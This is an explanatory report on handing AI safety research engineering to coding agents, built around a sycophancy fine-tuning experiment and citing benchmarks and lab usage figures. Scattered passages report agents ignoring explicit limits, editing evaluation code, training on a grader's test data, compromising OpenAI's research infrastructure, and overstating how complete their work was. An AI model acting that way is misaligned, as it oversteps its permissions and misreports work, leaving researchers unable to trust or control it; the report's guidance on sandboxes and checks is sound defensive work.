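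Usage data shows a similar division of labour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. But people might have kept the planning for themselves even if Claude could have done it well.

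An outside estimate suggests that AI speeds up research engineering only modestly more than work overall. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, estimates with low confidence that AI had the same effect as making Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times faster overall and about 1.75 times faster in research engineering.

Staff surveys are weak evidence too. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which covered earlier models, and concluded that it gave little evidence about overall risk. METR's objections included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. At least the objection about sample size also applies to the 18-person survey on Mythos Preview.

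Later system cards don't describe engineering as fully automated. In June 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers at AI research and development. In September it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its research scientists or research engineers, especially senior ones. Anthropic had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its research that it could attribute to AI, but it was less confident than in earlier reports, partly because of early signs of possible acceleration. The main weaknesses it found in Mythos 5.1 affect both engineering and interpretation. The model often stated easily checked guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims.

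## How does a researcher hand an experiment to a coding agent?

A researcher can delegate an experiment in stages and check each one before the agent starts the next. In the sycophancy experiment, a mistake in the data mixes takes minutes to fix before the 27 training runs, but another 18 hours of computing afterwards. The table shows the experiment in nine stages. Its last column lists likely faults, which have not been measured.

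| Stage | The agent receives | The agent produces | The researcher checks | Why work comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The question, measures and settings in writing | A plan and a list of unclear points | Whether the plan matches the intended experiment | The document left a choice open and the agent made it |
| Repository and documentation | Existing code, package guides, standing instructions | A small working example | Whether it uses the packages correctly | It called a function that doesn't exist |
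| Sandbox | A copy of the files and access to three chips | A trivial job that runs | What the agent can read, change and spend | It has too little access, or too much |
| Harness | Sample questions and the scoring rule | Scores for the starting model | Raw answers next to their scores | The scorer mishandles hedged replies |
| Pilot | One mix, one learning rate, one seed | One trained and scored model | Whether each stage used the right files | The code ran without errors on the wrong data |
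| Sweep | The list of 27 settings | 27 trained models | The list before launch | A setting never reached the training code |
| Monitoring and restarts | A rule for what counts as a crash | A log of failures and restarts | Whether any seed changed | It restarted a run that had merely gone badly |
| Analysis script | The score files and a formula for each average | Tables, error bars, charts | One average, recomputed by hand | The script skipped missing runs |
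| Report | The results and an outline | A draft that links each number to its run | Each claim against the results | The draft overstates the finding |

### The specification

The specification has to settle the choices that look like coding details but affect what the experiment measures. For the sycophancy experiment, it might contain these instructions:

- Report how often the model abandons a correct plain answer to match the user's false belief. Report the share of false beliefs endorsed across all 500 questions as a secondary measure.
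- Count "You may be right, though most sources say otherwise" as not agreeing. Put replies that fit neither category in a separate file.
- Train on three mixes at three learning rates with seeds 1, 2 and 3.
- If a machine fails, restart the run with the same seed. If the model produces nonsense, keep the run and record it as a failure of that setting.
- Do not change the held-out test or the scoring rule.
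- Use at most 60 chip-hours, and ask before going over.
- Finish with a table of 28 models that gives the settings, scores and log file for each.

The 27 two-hour runs need 54 chip-hours, so the budget leaves six for the pilot, scoring and restarts.

Agents don't always follow clear instructions. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ignored explicit rules about exploration time, paper length and how often to get reviews from an AI tool. Both runs also left more than half of the budget for model calls unspent, although the researchers had encouraged the agents to use it. A 27-run sweep is far less open-ended, but it is still safer to enforce limits in software where possible, for example with a job scheduler that refuses any launch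 that would take the total above 60 chip-hours.

### Documentation that agents can use

Agents handle common software better than the specialised packages many safety researchers use. A team that tried agents on interpretability work in 2025 found that the agents' mistakes with PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, were mostly small, such as using an argument that some versions lack. With interpretability packages, the agents often misunderstood how the whole package worked. Training data contains much less code for these packages. The packages the team tried to index for its coding tool had either no reference documentation or documentation in a format the tool couldn't use.

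The team suggested putting a whole package into one file for the agent to read, though the file can become very long, and shortening it can remove something the agent needs. It also had agents write guides to the package from their own mistakes. An agent attempts typical tasks and records each misunderstanding alongside code that works. A new agent then gets only the guide and a task, which tests whether the guide is good enough.

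This obstacle is now much smaller for researchers who write evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a free framework that the institute develops with Meridian Labs. The institute publishes two versions of the documentation for language models to read, the full text at about 185,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and an index of about 2,000 tokens from which an agent can fetch the pages it needs. A separate plugin helps coding agents monitor running evaluations, read the logs efficiently and analyse the results. Inspect also comes with more than 200 evaluations, so an agent can often adapt working code.

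Smaller interpretability packages may still lack anything similar. The 2025 team also wanted benchmarks that test agents specifically on safety packages, because without them it is hard to tell how much a guide or an index helps.

### Sandboxes and permissions

A sandbox is a closed-off environment where an agent can work without affecting anything outside it. In this experiment, the agent needs to edit the training and analysis code and launch jobs on three chips. It doesn't need access to other people's jobs, and it needs little internet access once it has downloaded the model.

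The same team found that agents sometimes changed evaluation code without being told to. For example, an agent fixing an error about the shape of the data could accidentally alter the scoring and make the results look much better or worse than they were. The team's remedy was a list of files the agent may change. Better models still need such a list, since Mythos Preview trained on a grader's test data. Ideally, the agent also can't read the held-out questions. It can write the harness using 20 sample questions in the same format, and the researcher can then run it on the real file.

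Frontier labs also have trouble containing agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its researchers use agents, reports that the company discovered agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, after the discovery, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with significant additional restrictions.

Permissions also determine when an agent has to stop and ask. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken pipeline, tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. For the sweep, a researcher could likewise let the agent fix the training code freely but require approval before it launches the 27 runs.

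### Building the harness

An evaluation in Inspect combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset pairs each input with a target, which is the right answer or guidance for grading. The solver obtains the model's answer, and the scorer grades it. For the sycophancy experiment, the dataset would have 1,500 rows, one for each answer a model must give. The solver only has to send each row to the model. Each row also needs a question number, because the main measure compares two answers to the same question.

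The scorer needs more care. Answers to factual questions can take many forms, so a model usually grades them. Inspect has a built-in scorer for this, but by default it uses the model under test as the grader. If the agent left that setting alone, each of the 28 models would grade its own answers. Fine-tuning could then change the sycophancy score by changing the grader, even if the answers stayed the same. A single setting can make one fixed model the grader for all 28, but somebody has to notice the problem first, because the code would run without errors.

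Inspect has its own sandbox, separate from the coding agent's, which confines the model under test when an evaluation lets that model run code. The sycophancy test doesn't need it because the models only write text.

Setting up tests seems to be one of the harder jobs to delegate. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete researchers' tasks without help. The Russian technology site iXBT reports success rates of 29% for building training and evaluation environments and 72% for answering technical questions (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). But a frontier lab's environments are probably much more complicated than a list of 1,500 questions.

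A researcher who doesn't yet know what brings out sycophancy could start with Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. The researcher describes a situation in plain English, such as a user who is proud of a business plan with an obvious flaw. An auditor model plays the user and talks to the target model over several turns, simulating any software tools the situation requires. A judge model then scores the transcripts, so the researcher can read the most worrying ones first. This is a quick way to find behaviour worth studying, but the auditor adapts to each reply, so each model faces a slightly different conversation. A fixed set of questions is better for comparing 28 models.

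### From the pilot to the report

The pilot takes one short training run through every stage, from the data to a chart, but doesn't need the full test. The UK AI Security Institute's examples use only 50 questions during development. At that size, a sycophancy score near 40% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the pilot can show that the code works but not whether the training had an effect.

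This is the best time to read the agent's work closely. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers complained of "AI slop", meaning poor work that needs close review before anyone scales it up. BlueDot Impact claims that newcomers can set up a whole experiment in minutes with Claude Code. Even if that's true, checking the experiment could easily take longer.

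OpenAI's agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at launching them. According to Infobae, they completed 79% of monitoring tasks without help but only 35% of launches. One plausible reason is that a launch requires the data, settings, code and machines to all be right, while monitoring mostly involves reading logs and comparing them with what should happen. Before the sweep, the agent can print the 27 combinations of mix, learning rate and seed, which the researcher can check in a minute or two.

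During the sweep, the agent follows the specification's rule on restarts. If a machine fails halfway through run 14, the agent restarts the run with the same seed and records why. If run 14 finishes but the model produces nonsense, the agent does not rerun it. The researcher can compare the restart log with the list of seeds to check that no unstable setting got extra chances.

The analysis script turns the logs into nine averages, one for each combination of mix and learning rate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports a 58% success rate for analysis tasks at OpenAI between August and October. Recomputing one average from its three runs takes a few minutes and would show if the script had silently left one out.

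A caveat in an agent's draft report may be unfinished work. In the experiment with the two unpublished papers, the agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of fixing the problems. If the draft notes that two runs are missing, the researcher can send it back and use four chip-hours to complete them.

### Memory files, parallel agents and subagents

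An agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and a new session normally starts with no knowledge of the last one. In the 2025 interpretability project, agents repeated mistakes from session to session. They kept misusing one feature of NNsight, a package for inspecting models' internal workings, even when they had working examples.

A memory file helps with this. It is a text file, usually kept with the code, that the agent reads at the start of each session and adds to as it works. In the sycophancy experiment, it might record that the grader must be set explicitly, that run 14 restarted after a disk filled up, and that the scores in one folder predate a bug fix. Someone has to prune the file, since an outdated note can mislead the agent in the next session. Developers have started to build similar features into their products. The Rundown AI reports that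 OpenAI has described experimental support in Codex for keeping notes across context windows and searching earlier context. Forgetting is therefore a smaller problem than in 2025, though an agent can only benefit from a lesson that somebody wrote down.

Researchers can also run several agents in parallel. One might write the training pipeline while another writes the harness, each in its own copy of the repository so they don't overwrite each other's changes. The agents need to agree in advance on where the trained models will be saved and in what format, or the harness won't be able to load them.

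A subagent is an agent that another agent launches to do part of its task. During the sweep, the main agent could give each of 27 subagents one log to read and ask for a three-line summary. This keeps thousands of lines of logs out of the main agent's context window, but a summary can leave out an important detail. For example, a subagent might report that a run finished normally even though the resulting model produces nonsense.

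Some products now organise this automatically. OpenAI offers a GPT-5.6 setting that coordinates four agents by default, which uses more tokens but gives faster and stronger results on demanding tasks. Extra agents can't shorten some stages, such as the 18-hour sweep.

### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI's September account gives the most detailed figures on delegation at a frontier lab. In mid-August 2026, agents across its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total working time was still less than the human staff's. Measured by cost, the researcher at the 90th percentile used agents more than ten times as much as the median researcher.

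The 3.1 figure measures agent activity rather than output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day and points out that it doesn't establish a 3.1-fold gain in productivity. Agents can run in parallel, and the total includes subagents. An agent that watched the sycophancy sweep continuously for 18 hours would add 2.25 agent-days, even if it never had to act.

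OpenAI also sorted the text its agents generated into the categories of Epoch AI's task list. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. That fits the sycophancy experiment, where the researcher writes the specification and the agent does most of the remaining work. But counting text understates planning, because a decision to drop a project might take one sentence while a training pipeline takes hundreds of lines.

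Researchers also asked their colleagues for technical help less often. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Daily posts fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved. These declines are useful evidence because they reflect what researchers did when they got stuck, rather than what they said about agents, but they don't show whether the agents' answers were right.

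In the six months before the report, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A single short correction counts as an intervention, so the figure doesn't measure how much work the interventions involved. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its definition allows for frequent interventions, since it describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

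These figures all have important limits. OpenAI measured its own staff using its own products, and an AI system judged whether each task succeeded. The success rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and doesn't report safety staff separately. It also found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its computing power had grown significantly since 2025, so researchers would probably have run more experiments even without agents.

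The November update suggests that delegation kept growing. The Rundown AI reports that researchers averaged 5.7 agent-days per day in October, and that more than two thirds of them averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once. According to iXBT, more than a tenth ran at least 16. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the rise.

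In the update, according to Infobae, researchers who worked on safety monitoring for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra credited people with every idea they named, whereas some pre-training researchers said that Codex had helped to develop ideas for the newer model. TechRadar reports that documented contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, but OpenAI attributes this to recruitment and to existing staff moving into the area. The figure measures how much work people put into safety and gives little indication of how much of that work they handed to agents.

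## Which engineering tasks do agents find easy, and which hard?

Coding agents do best where a mistake shows up quickly on one machine, and worst on training runs that use many machines. The table orders six kinds of safety engineering from easiest to hardest. Nobody seems to have tested agents on all six, so the order is inferred from benchmarks, companies' own figures and the ways each kind of work goes wrong. The entries are rough estimates for an ordinary project. Interpretability code and reinforcement-learning environments could well swap places.

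| Task | Time to check an attempt | Cost of an attempt | Can a local check show that it is right? | Undocumented knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots and analysis scripts | Seconds | Almost nothing | Yes | Little |
| Evaluations that call a model through an interface | Minutes | A few dollars | Mostly, by reading raw answers | Little |
| Fine-tuning on one chip | Hours | A few chip-hours | Mostly, with a short run and a held-out test | Some |
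| Interpretability code | Minutes | Little | Partly | A lot for smaller packages |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Minutes for the code, days for its effect on a model | Up to hundreds of chip-hours | Partly | A lot |
| Training on many machines | Seconds for a crash, days for a subtle fault | Up to thousands of chip-hours | Only with a trusted reference | A lot |

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, gives a comparable order for commercial software in his letter *Coding Agents Accelerate Some Software Tasks More Than Others*. He writes that agents speed up front-end work (the part of a website that users see) the most, followed by servers and databases, then infrastructure, then research. Agents know the popular front-end languages well and can check a page by opening it in a browser. He rarely trusts them with critical infrastructure decisions, because they know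 less about the trade-offs, testing takes time, and a fault such as a wrong network setting can be extremely hard to find. This is one practitioner's opinion, without measurements, but his reasons overlap with the four causes in the table's columns.

### Charts, evaluations and small training runs

An agent that draws a chart can open the image, notice a wrong axis and redraw it within seconds. An evaluation takes a little longer, because the harness sends questions to a model hosted elsewhere and waits for the answers. Evaluations can also contain silent errors. If 100 of 500 requests time out and the harness scores each empty reply as not agreeing with the user, a model that endorses 40% of users' false beliefs will score about 32%. But someone who reads 20 raw answers at random has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one blank.

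As recently as 2025, complete machine-learning experiments were much too hard for agents. RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, compared agents with people on only seven research tasks. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 461 tasks drawn from 51 published papers. Each agent received a research question, an outline of the method, four GPUs and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. The best agent produced a correct design, correct code that ran, and a correct conclusion in 0.5% of the tasks checked.

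That figure is low partly because one mistake anywhere counted as failure. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 35% of the required pieces of code right, and 33% of its programs ran, but only 15% both ran and suited the experiment. Missing pieces of code and badly configured software were among the most common failures.

Later results are much better, but they come from different tasks. On CORE-Bench, where a model only has to rerun a paper's existing code, Anthropic reports that success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark that limits agents to one graphics card, reports that current agents can design, write and debug substantial machine-learning pipelines within minutes.

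Anthropic's training-speed task, which it repeats with each new model, shows the same trend. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times eleven months later. Anthropic's human comparison stops at a fourfold speedup, so nobody knows how long a person would take to reach 52 times. The task also suits agents because it can be graded by its outcome.

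### The NanoGPT speedrun

AI agents have helped set records in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition on a task that people had already worked hard to speed up. Contributors try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the least time on eight chips. METR classified all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Four of the records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, are credited to an AI agent alongside a person.

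METR judged none of the ideas behind the agents' four records to be deep. For example, one agent rewrote a low-level calculation to merge several steps, and another improved how a calculation reads memory. But the ideas behind many human records were no deeper. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced a speedup of about 21 times, and more original ideas accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5. METR concludes that four records are too few to tell whether agents have shallower ideas than people.

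One agent also found that the compiled code had ignored a setting for months and no contributor had noticed. If the same fault affected the learning-rate setting in the sycophancy sweep, the 27 runs would cover only nine distinct configurations, each run three times.

Nobody has published how many failed attempts, how much computing power or how much human direction lay behind the four records. METR (2026) warns that reports of this kind favour successes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) gives some of these figures for a later experiment. Two agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes and allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer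 than the human baseline of 2,990. In the company's later comparison of 18 models, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best result was 2,726 steps. So agents can beat people on this kind of problem, but they may need thousands of attempts, each using little computing power.

### Interpretability code and reinforcement-learning environments

Interpretability code reads a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to an answer. Agents struggle with it because the wrong activations look much like the right ones, not because it is slow or expensive to run. It usually takes minutes on one or two chips. Suppose the researcher wants the activations at the last word of each question, and the program has added filler to the end of the shorter questions to make them all the same length. If the code reads the last position, it gets filler for most of the questions. The result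 still has the right shape, and a chart of it may even show a pattern.

One local check is to copy a model's activations at one layer and put the same numbers back, which shouldn't change the model's answer. This would catch a faulty write, but not a read from the wrong word. The specialised packages also make this work harder, since agents in 2025 misunderstood them much more often than they misunderstood PyTorch.

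*TensorBench* (2026) tested agents on another specialised codebase, a framework that compiles operations on large arrays of numbers. Seven agents had up to two hours per task, and their pass rates ranged from 22.1% to 64.8%. This is only indirect evidence about interpretability work, because the benchmark has tests that check whether the code is correct, which interpretability researchers often lack.

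A reinforcement-learning environment gives a model a task, lets it act and scores the result. An agent building one has to write the scoring rule, and training then reinforces whatever raises the score. If an environment rewards a model for disagreeing with false beliefs but never includes a user who is right, the model can get the maximum score by disagreeing with everyone. The code has no ordinary bug and would pass a test on a few sample replies, so the flaw appears only after training, when the model starts to contradict users who are right, such as those who say that Paris is in France.

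There is little direct evidence on these environments. The best figure is OpenAI's 29% success rate for building environments, which combines those for training and evaluation.

### How a training run uses many machines

A large model needs more memory and computing power than one chip can offer, so engineers divide the work in three main ways.

- In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. Each chip computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error. The chips average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical.
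- Tensor parallelism splits single layers. A layer multiplies its input by a large table of weights. One chip can hold half of the table's columns and another chip the other half, and they combine their results before going on.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers. With 32 layers on four chips, one chip computes layers 1 to 8 and passes the result to the chip with layers 9 to 16. The program cuts each batch of examples into small pieces so that all four chips have something to do.

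Large training runs combine several ways of splitting the work across chips. A run on 128 chips might keep four copies of the model, divide each copy into four blocks of layers and spread every layer over eight chips (4 × 4 × 8 = 128). The program then has to send the right numbers between the right chips at every step. Hardware faults make this harder. *FailBench* (2026), a test of how well training systems survive crashes, describes failure at this scale as routine.

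When a run crashes or freezes, the engineer knows something is wrong. But many mistakes in exchanging numbers don't stop the program, because it can keep computing with the wrong values. Training then reduces the error on a slightly different calculation, so the loss keeps falling.

For example, suppose one chip's share of a batch has 100 words of polite correction and another's has 900 words of ordinary conversation. The correct average loss counts all 1,000 words equally. If each chip averages over its own words and the program then averages the two results, each word of correction counts nine times as much as each word of conversation. The run finishes normally, but the researcher has in effect trained on a different data mix, which is one of the things the sycophancy experiment is supposed to vary.

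*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a real bug in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework. With tensor parallelism switched on, the program looked up the wrong entries in the table that turns words into numbers. The loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run.

Silent faults are common even in established frameworks. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system that Amazon uses before it trains newly released models. Across three frameworks and five models, the system found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. The paper also cites a study of another company's platform, where engineers needed 34.7 hours on average to diagnose a training failure that had been escalated to them.

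### What makes the hard tasks hard

Training on many machines is slow to check, expensive to attempt, hard to verify locally and full of undocumented detail, so we can't tell from it which of these adds most to the difficulty for agents. Some other cases separate these factors better.

How hard a task is for agents seems to depend most on whether they can check their work locally. *Generated, Parallel, Scalable?* (2026) tested agents that wrote parallel Julia programs for supercomputers. All the agents produced programs that ran on small problems with up to four processes. On larger problems or with more processes, some of the same programs froze, crashed or ran out of memory. The small tests had exposed simple errors but not the faults that appear only at scale.

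Better checks can change how well agents do. In *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent wrote a complete training framework from an empty repository for each of seven combinations of model and hardware. The agent first had to reproduce exactly the intermediate numbers of an established reference framework, such as Megatron-LM, so that any wrong number could be traced to the operation that produced it. It could then reorganise the calculation to make it faster, as long as real training runs matched the reference in quality. The agent couldn't edit the tests, and a second agent looked for cheating.

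All seven frameworks ended up faster than their references. The share of the chips' theoretical computing power that did useful work rose by 4.7% to 33.2% in relative terms. In one case the agent passed Megatron-LM after about ten hours and reached its final speed two to three days later.

Two other runs removed some or all of the support. With none of it, the agent sped up training by storing the optimizer's numbers less precisely, and nothing established that the resulting model would be as good. The second run, on a different model, kept the intermediate targets but removed the rule for acceptable quality. The agent still treated exact agreement as required and got stuck near 37% of theoretical computing power, compared with 46% under the full system. Each result comes from a single run, and the first run removed much more than the local checks, so the evidence is only suggestive.

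How long a check takes depends on the check as well as the task. Jiang and colleagues' tool compares one training step on many chips with the same step on a single chip, layer by layer. It finds in one step the kind of bug that took 4,000 steps to show in the loss. Deciding how large a difference to ignore is difficult because computers round numbers and the rounding errors grow from layer to layer. The tool runs the single-chip version twice, the second time with tiny random changes to the input, and uses the differences between the two runs to set the threshold. It found 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM.

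Wen and colleagues use even simpler tricks. For example, before loading a model, their system sets every weight to NaN ("not a number"), so any weight the loader skipped is easy to see. They still run the full model for longer periods, because some faults depend on the model's size or build up over many steps.

The compute each attempt needs limits how often an agent can try again. Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs averaged about 1.4 chip-hours each, or about 14,000 in total. A one-day run on 16 machines with eight chips each takes 3,072 chip-hours, so the same total would cover only four such runs. An agent can't rely on trial and error with runs that large unless it tests most of its ideas on something smaller.

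In *Φ-Bench* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 had to improve a small model's training under a fixed computing budget. It built short local experiments, confirmed that their results agreed with the full measurement, and used them to discard weak ideas. When one change seemed to slow training down, it found that the delay came from the program recompiling, repeated the comparison fairly, and kept the change. Two weaker models used their official submissions for debugging, and one wasted a submission on a model file that wouldn't load. The analysis covers a single task.

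Missing documentation is the best explanation for agents' trouble with interpretability packages, where attempts are fast and need little compute. It affects distributed training too. Wen and colleagues cite a study of deep-learning software which found that half of the bugs between packages showed up in a different package from the one that caused them. No single package's manual would help much with those bugs. An agent built by He and colleagues was given a collection of past optimization experience, including which changes slow a program down at first but speed it up later. They argue that without this collection the agent stops at the nearest small improvement, but they didn't test its effect separately.

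### What time horizons add

METR defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. Anthropic cites a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The horizon used to double about every seven months, but more recently it has doubled about every four.

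METR treats time-horizon estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures and finding the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. If a model completes nearly all the long tasks, there are too few failures to locate that point, so a small change in the results can move the estimate by many hours.

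The human times for long tasks are also doubtful. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data gives 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's own task and 10 for the hard version. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the margins of error are too wide to separate models with obviously different abilities. The ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the models came out 15 months apart. These problems are much too small to explain the rise over several years, but they make comparisons between two recent models weak.

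How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard agents find each of the six tasks. A person might spend two days on an evaluation harness that an agent can write and test in an hour, and half an hour on a setting for a 128-chip run that the agent gets wrong without noticing. An agent that succeeds half the time still leaves people a lot to do. Even in most of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI, people stepped in at least once.

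### Is the hard end closing?

Agents are improving at infrastructure work, especially when they have a reference to copy or a number to improve. Anthropic describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation, and in about two hours it found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. The failure was easy to notice, though, and Claude could reproduce it at will.

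Results are mixed for code that runs on several machines. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) asked models to write distributed versions of machine-learning programs and ran them on up to 16 chips in four machines. With hints about the communication library, eight of Qwen3.8-27B's 11 answers ran faster than PyTorch's own distributed version. Two other models' programs ran at a fifth to a half of PyTorch's speed.

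Results on Φ-Bench look less encouraging, but its scoring is so strict that an agent can do competent work and still score low. The benchmark contains 85 tasks from real training and serving software, and the best of eight models, Claude Opus 5, scored 36.5%. If the reference solution doubles the speed of the original code, an agent that also doubles it gets zero, and an agent must quadruple it to get full marks.

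Opus 5 scored 63% on the most open-ended tasks, where it had to find the slow parts of a whole system itself, but only 22% on tasks that involved adding or improving a feature across many files. There were only ten open-ended tasks, and many of them allowed up to 16 scored submissions, which may have raised its score. Every task ran on one chip, so the benchmark gives no direct evidence about training on many machines.

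ForgeTrain is stronger evidence that the gap is closing, but its longer correctness runs used at most 32 chips and models of up to about one billion weights. He and colleagues say they have not tested larger models or long-term maintenance. They also report that models trained on the new frameworks matched the reference models to within one percentage point on average across benchmarks. However, the one-billion-weight model scored 4.7 points lower than its reference on a reasoning test and 3.5 points higher on a programming test. These may be chance differences between runs, but a safety researcher who cares about one behaviour can't rely on an average over eight tests.

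Amazon's system works at a larger scale, with recommended training set-ups of up to 16 machines with eight chips each. Agents choose and run the checks and suggest causes for failures. A person approves the plan, decides on critical changes and confirms every problem. Agents therefore now do much of the work on hard tasks, but they depend on checks and references that people set up beforehand. A safety researcher who invents a new training method may have no reference to compare it with.

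### How often safety research needs many machines

Most small safety projects probably never require engineering work on distributed computing, although nobody seems to have counted. When an evaluation calls a model through an API, the company that runs the model handles the distributed computing. If a researcher only needs outputs from a large open model, standard software can split the model across a few chips.

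The hardware needed for training depends mainly on the model's size. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which covers the weight, its gradient and the optimizer's records. A model with one billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. Eight billion weights need about 128 gigabytes, or at least two chips, and 70 billion need about 1,120 gigabytes, or at least 14 chips in two machines. Researchers often reduce the memory needed by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones. The frozen weights take about two bytes each, so an eight-billion-weight model fits on one chip.

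Safety research needs many machines when it studies large-scale training itself, such as whether a method that reduces sycophancy in a small model still works when a company applies reinforcement learning to its largest model. That work happens mostly at frontier labs, which have engineers to maintain the training system. A small group is more likely to use data parallelism, the simplest way to split training across chips, on a single machine with eight chips. *Silent Inconsistency in Data-Parallel Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that synchronising the chips doesn't guarantee that their losses and gradients are consistent, and proposes comparing these during training. A researcher can also have the agent run the same training step, with the same examples, on one chip and on all eight. If the losses or gradients differ by more than rounding can explain, the agent should find out why before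 it starts the sweep.

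## How much working time do coding agents save?

Coding agents probably save most technical workers some time, but estimates of how much vary widely. In early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. In January 2026, one person's work with Claude Code took about a twelfth of the time it would have taken by hand, according to an AI model's estimate. Better agents explain part of the difference. Much of the rest depends on whether researchers measured the time people took on fixed tasks, the amount of work they produced, or people's own impressions.

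### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 developers. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

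Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economics experts predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. They also spent somewhat more time idle.

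The 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. The models are long out of date, and these developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add. Becker and colleagues consider the result consistent with large savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and the sycophancy experiment is closer to those cases. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured result is more relevant today, because several later estimates rely on what people believe.

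### Why the follow-up trial probably came out too low

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, which makes them about 1.2 times as fast, and that new recruits took 4% less time. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits, so both include no effect.

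METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because by then some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Others joined but held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

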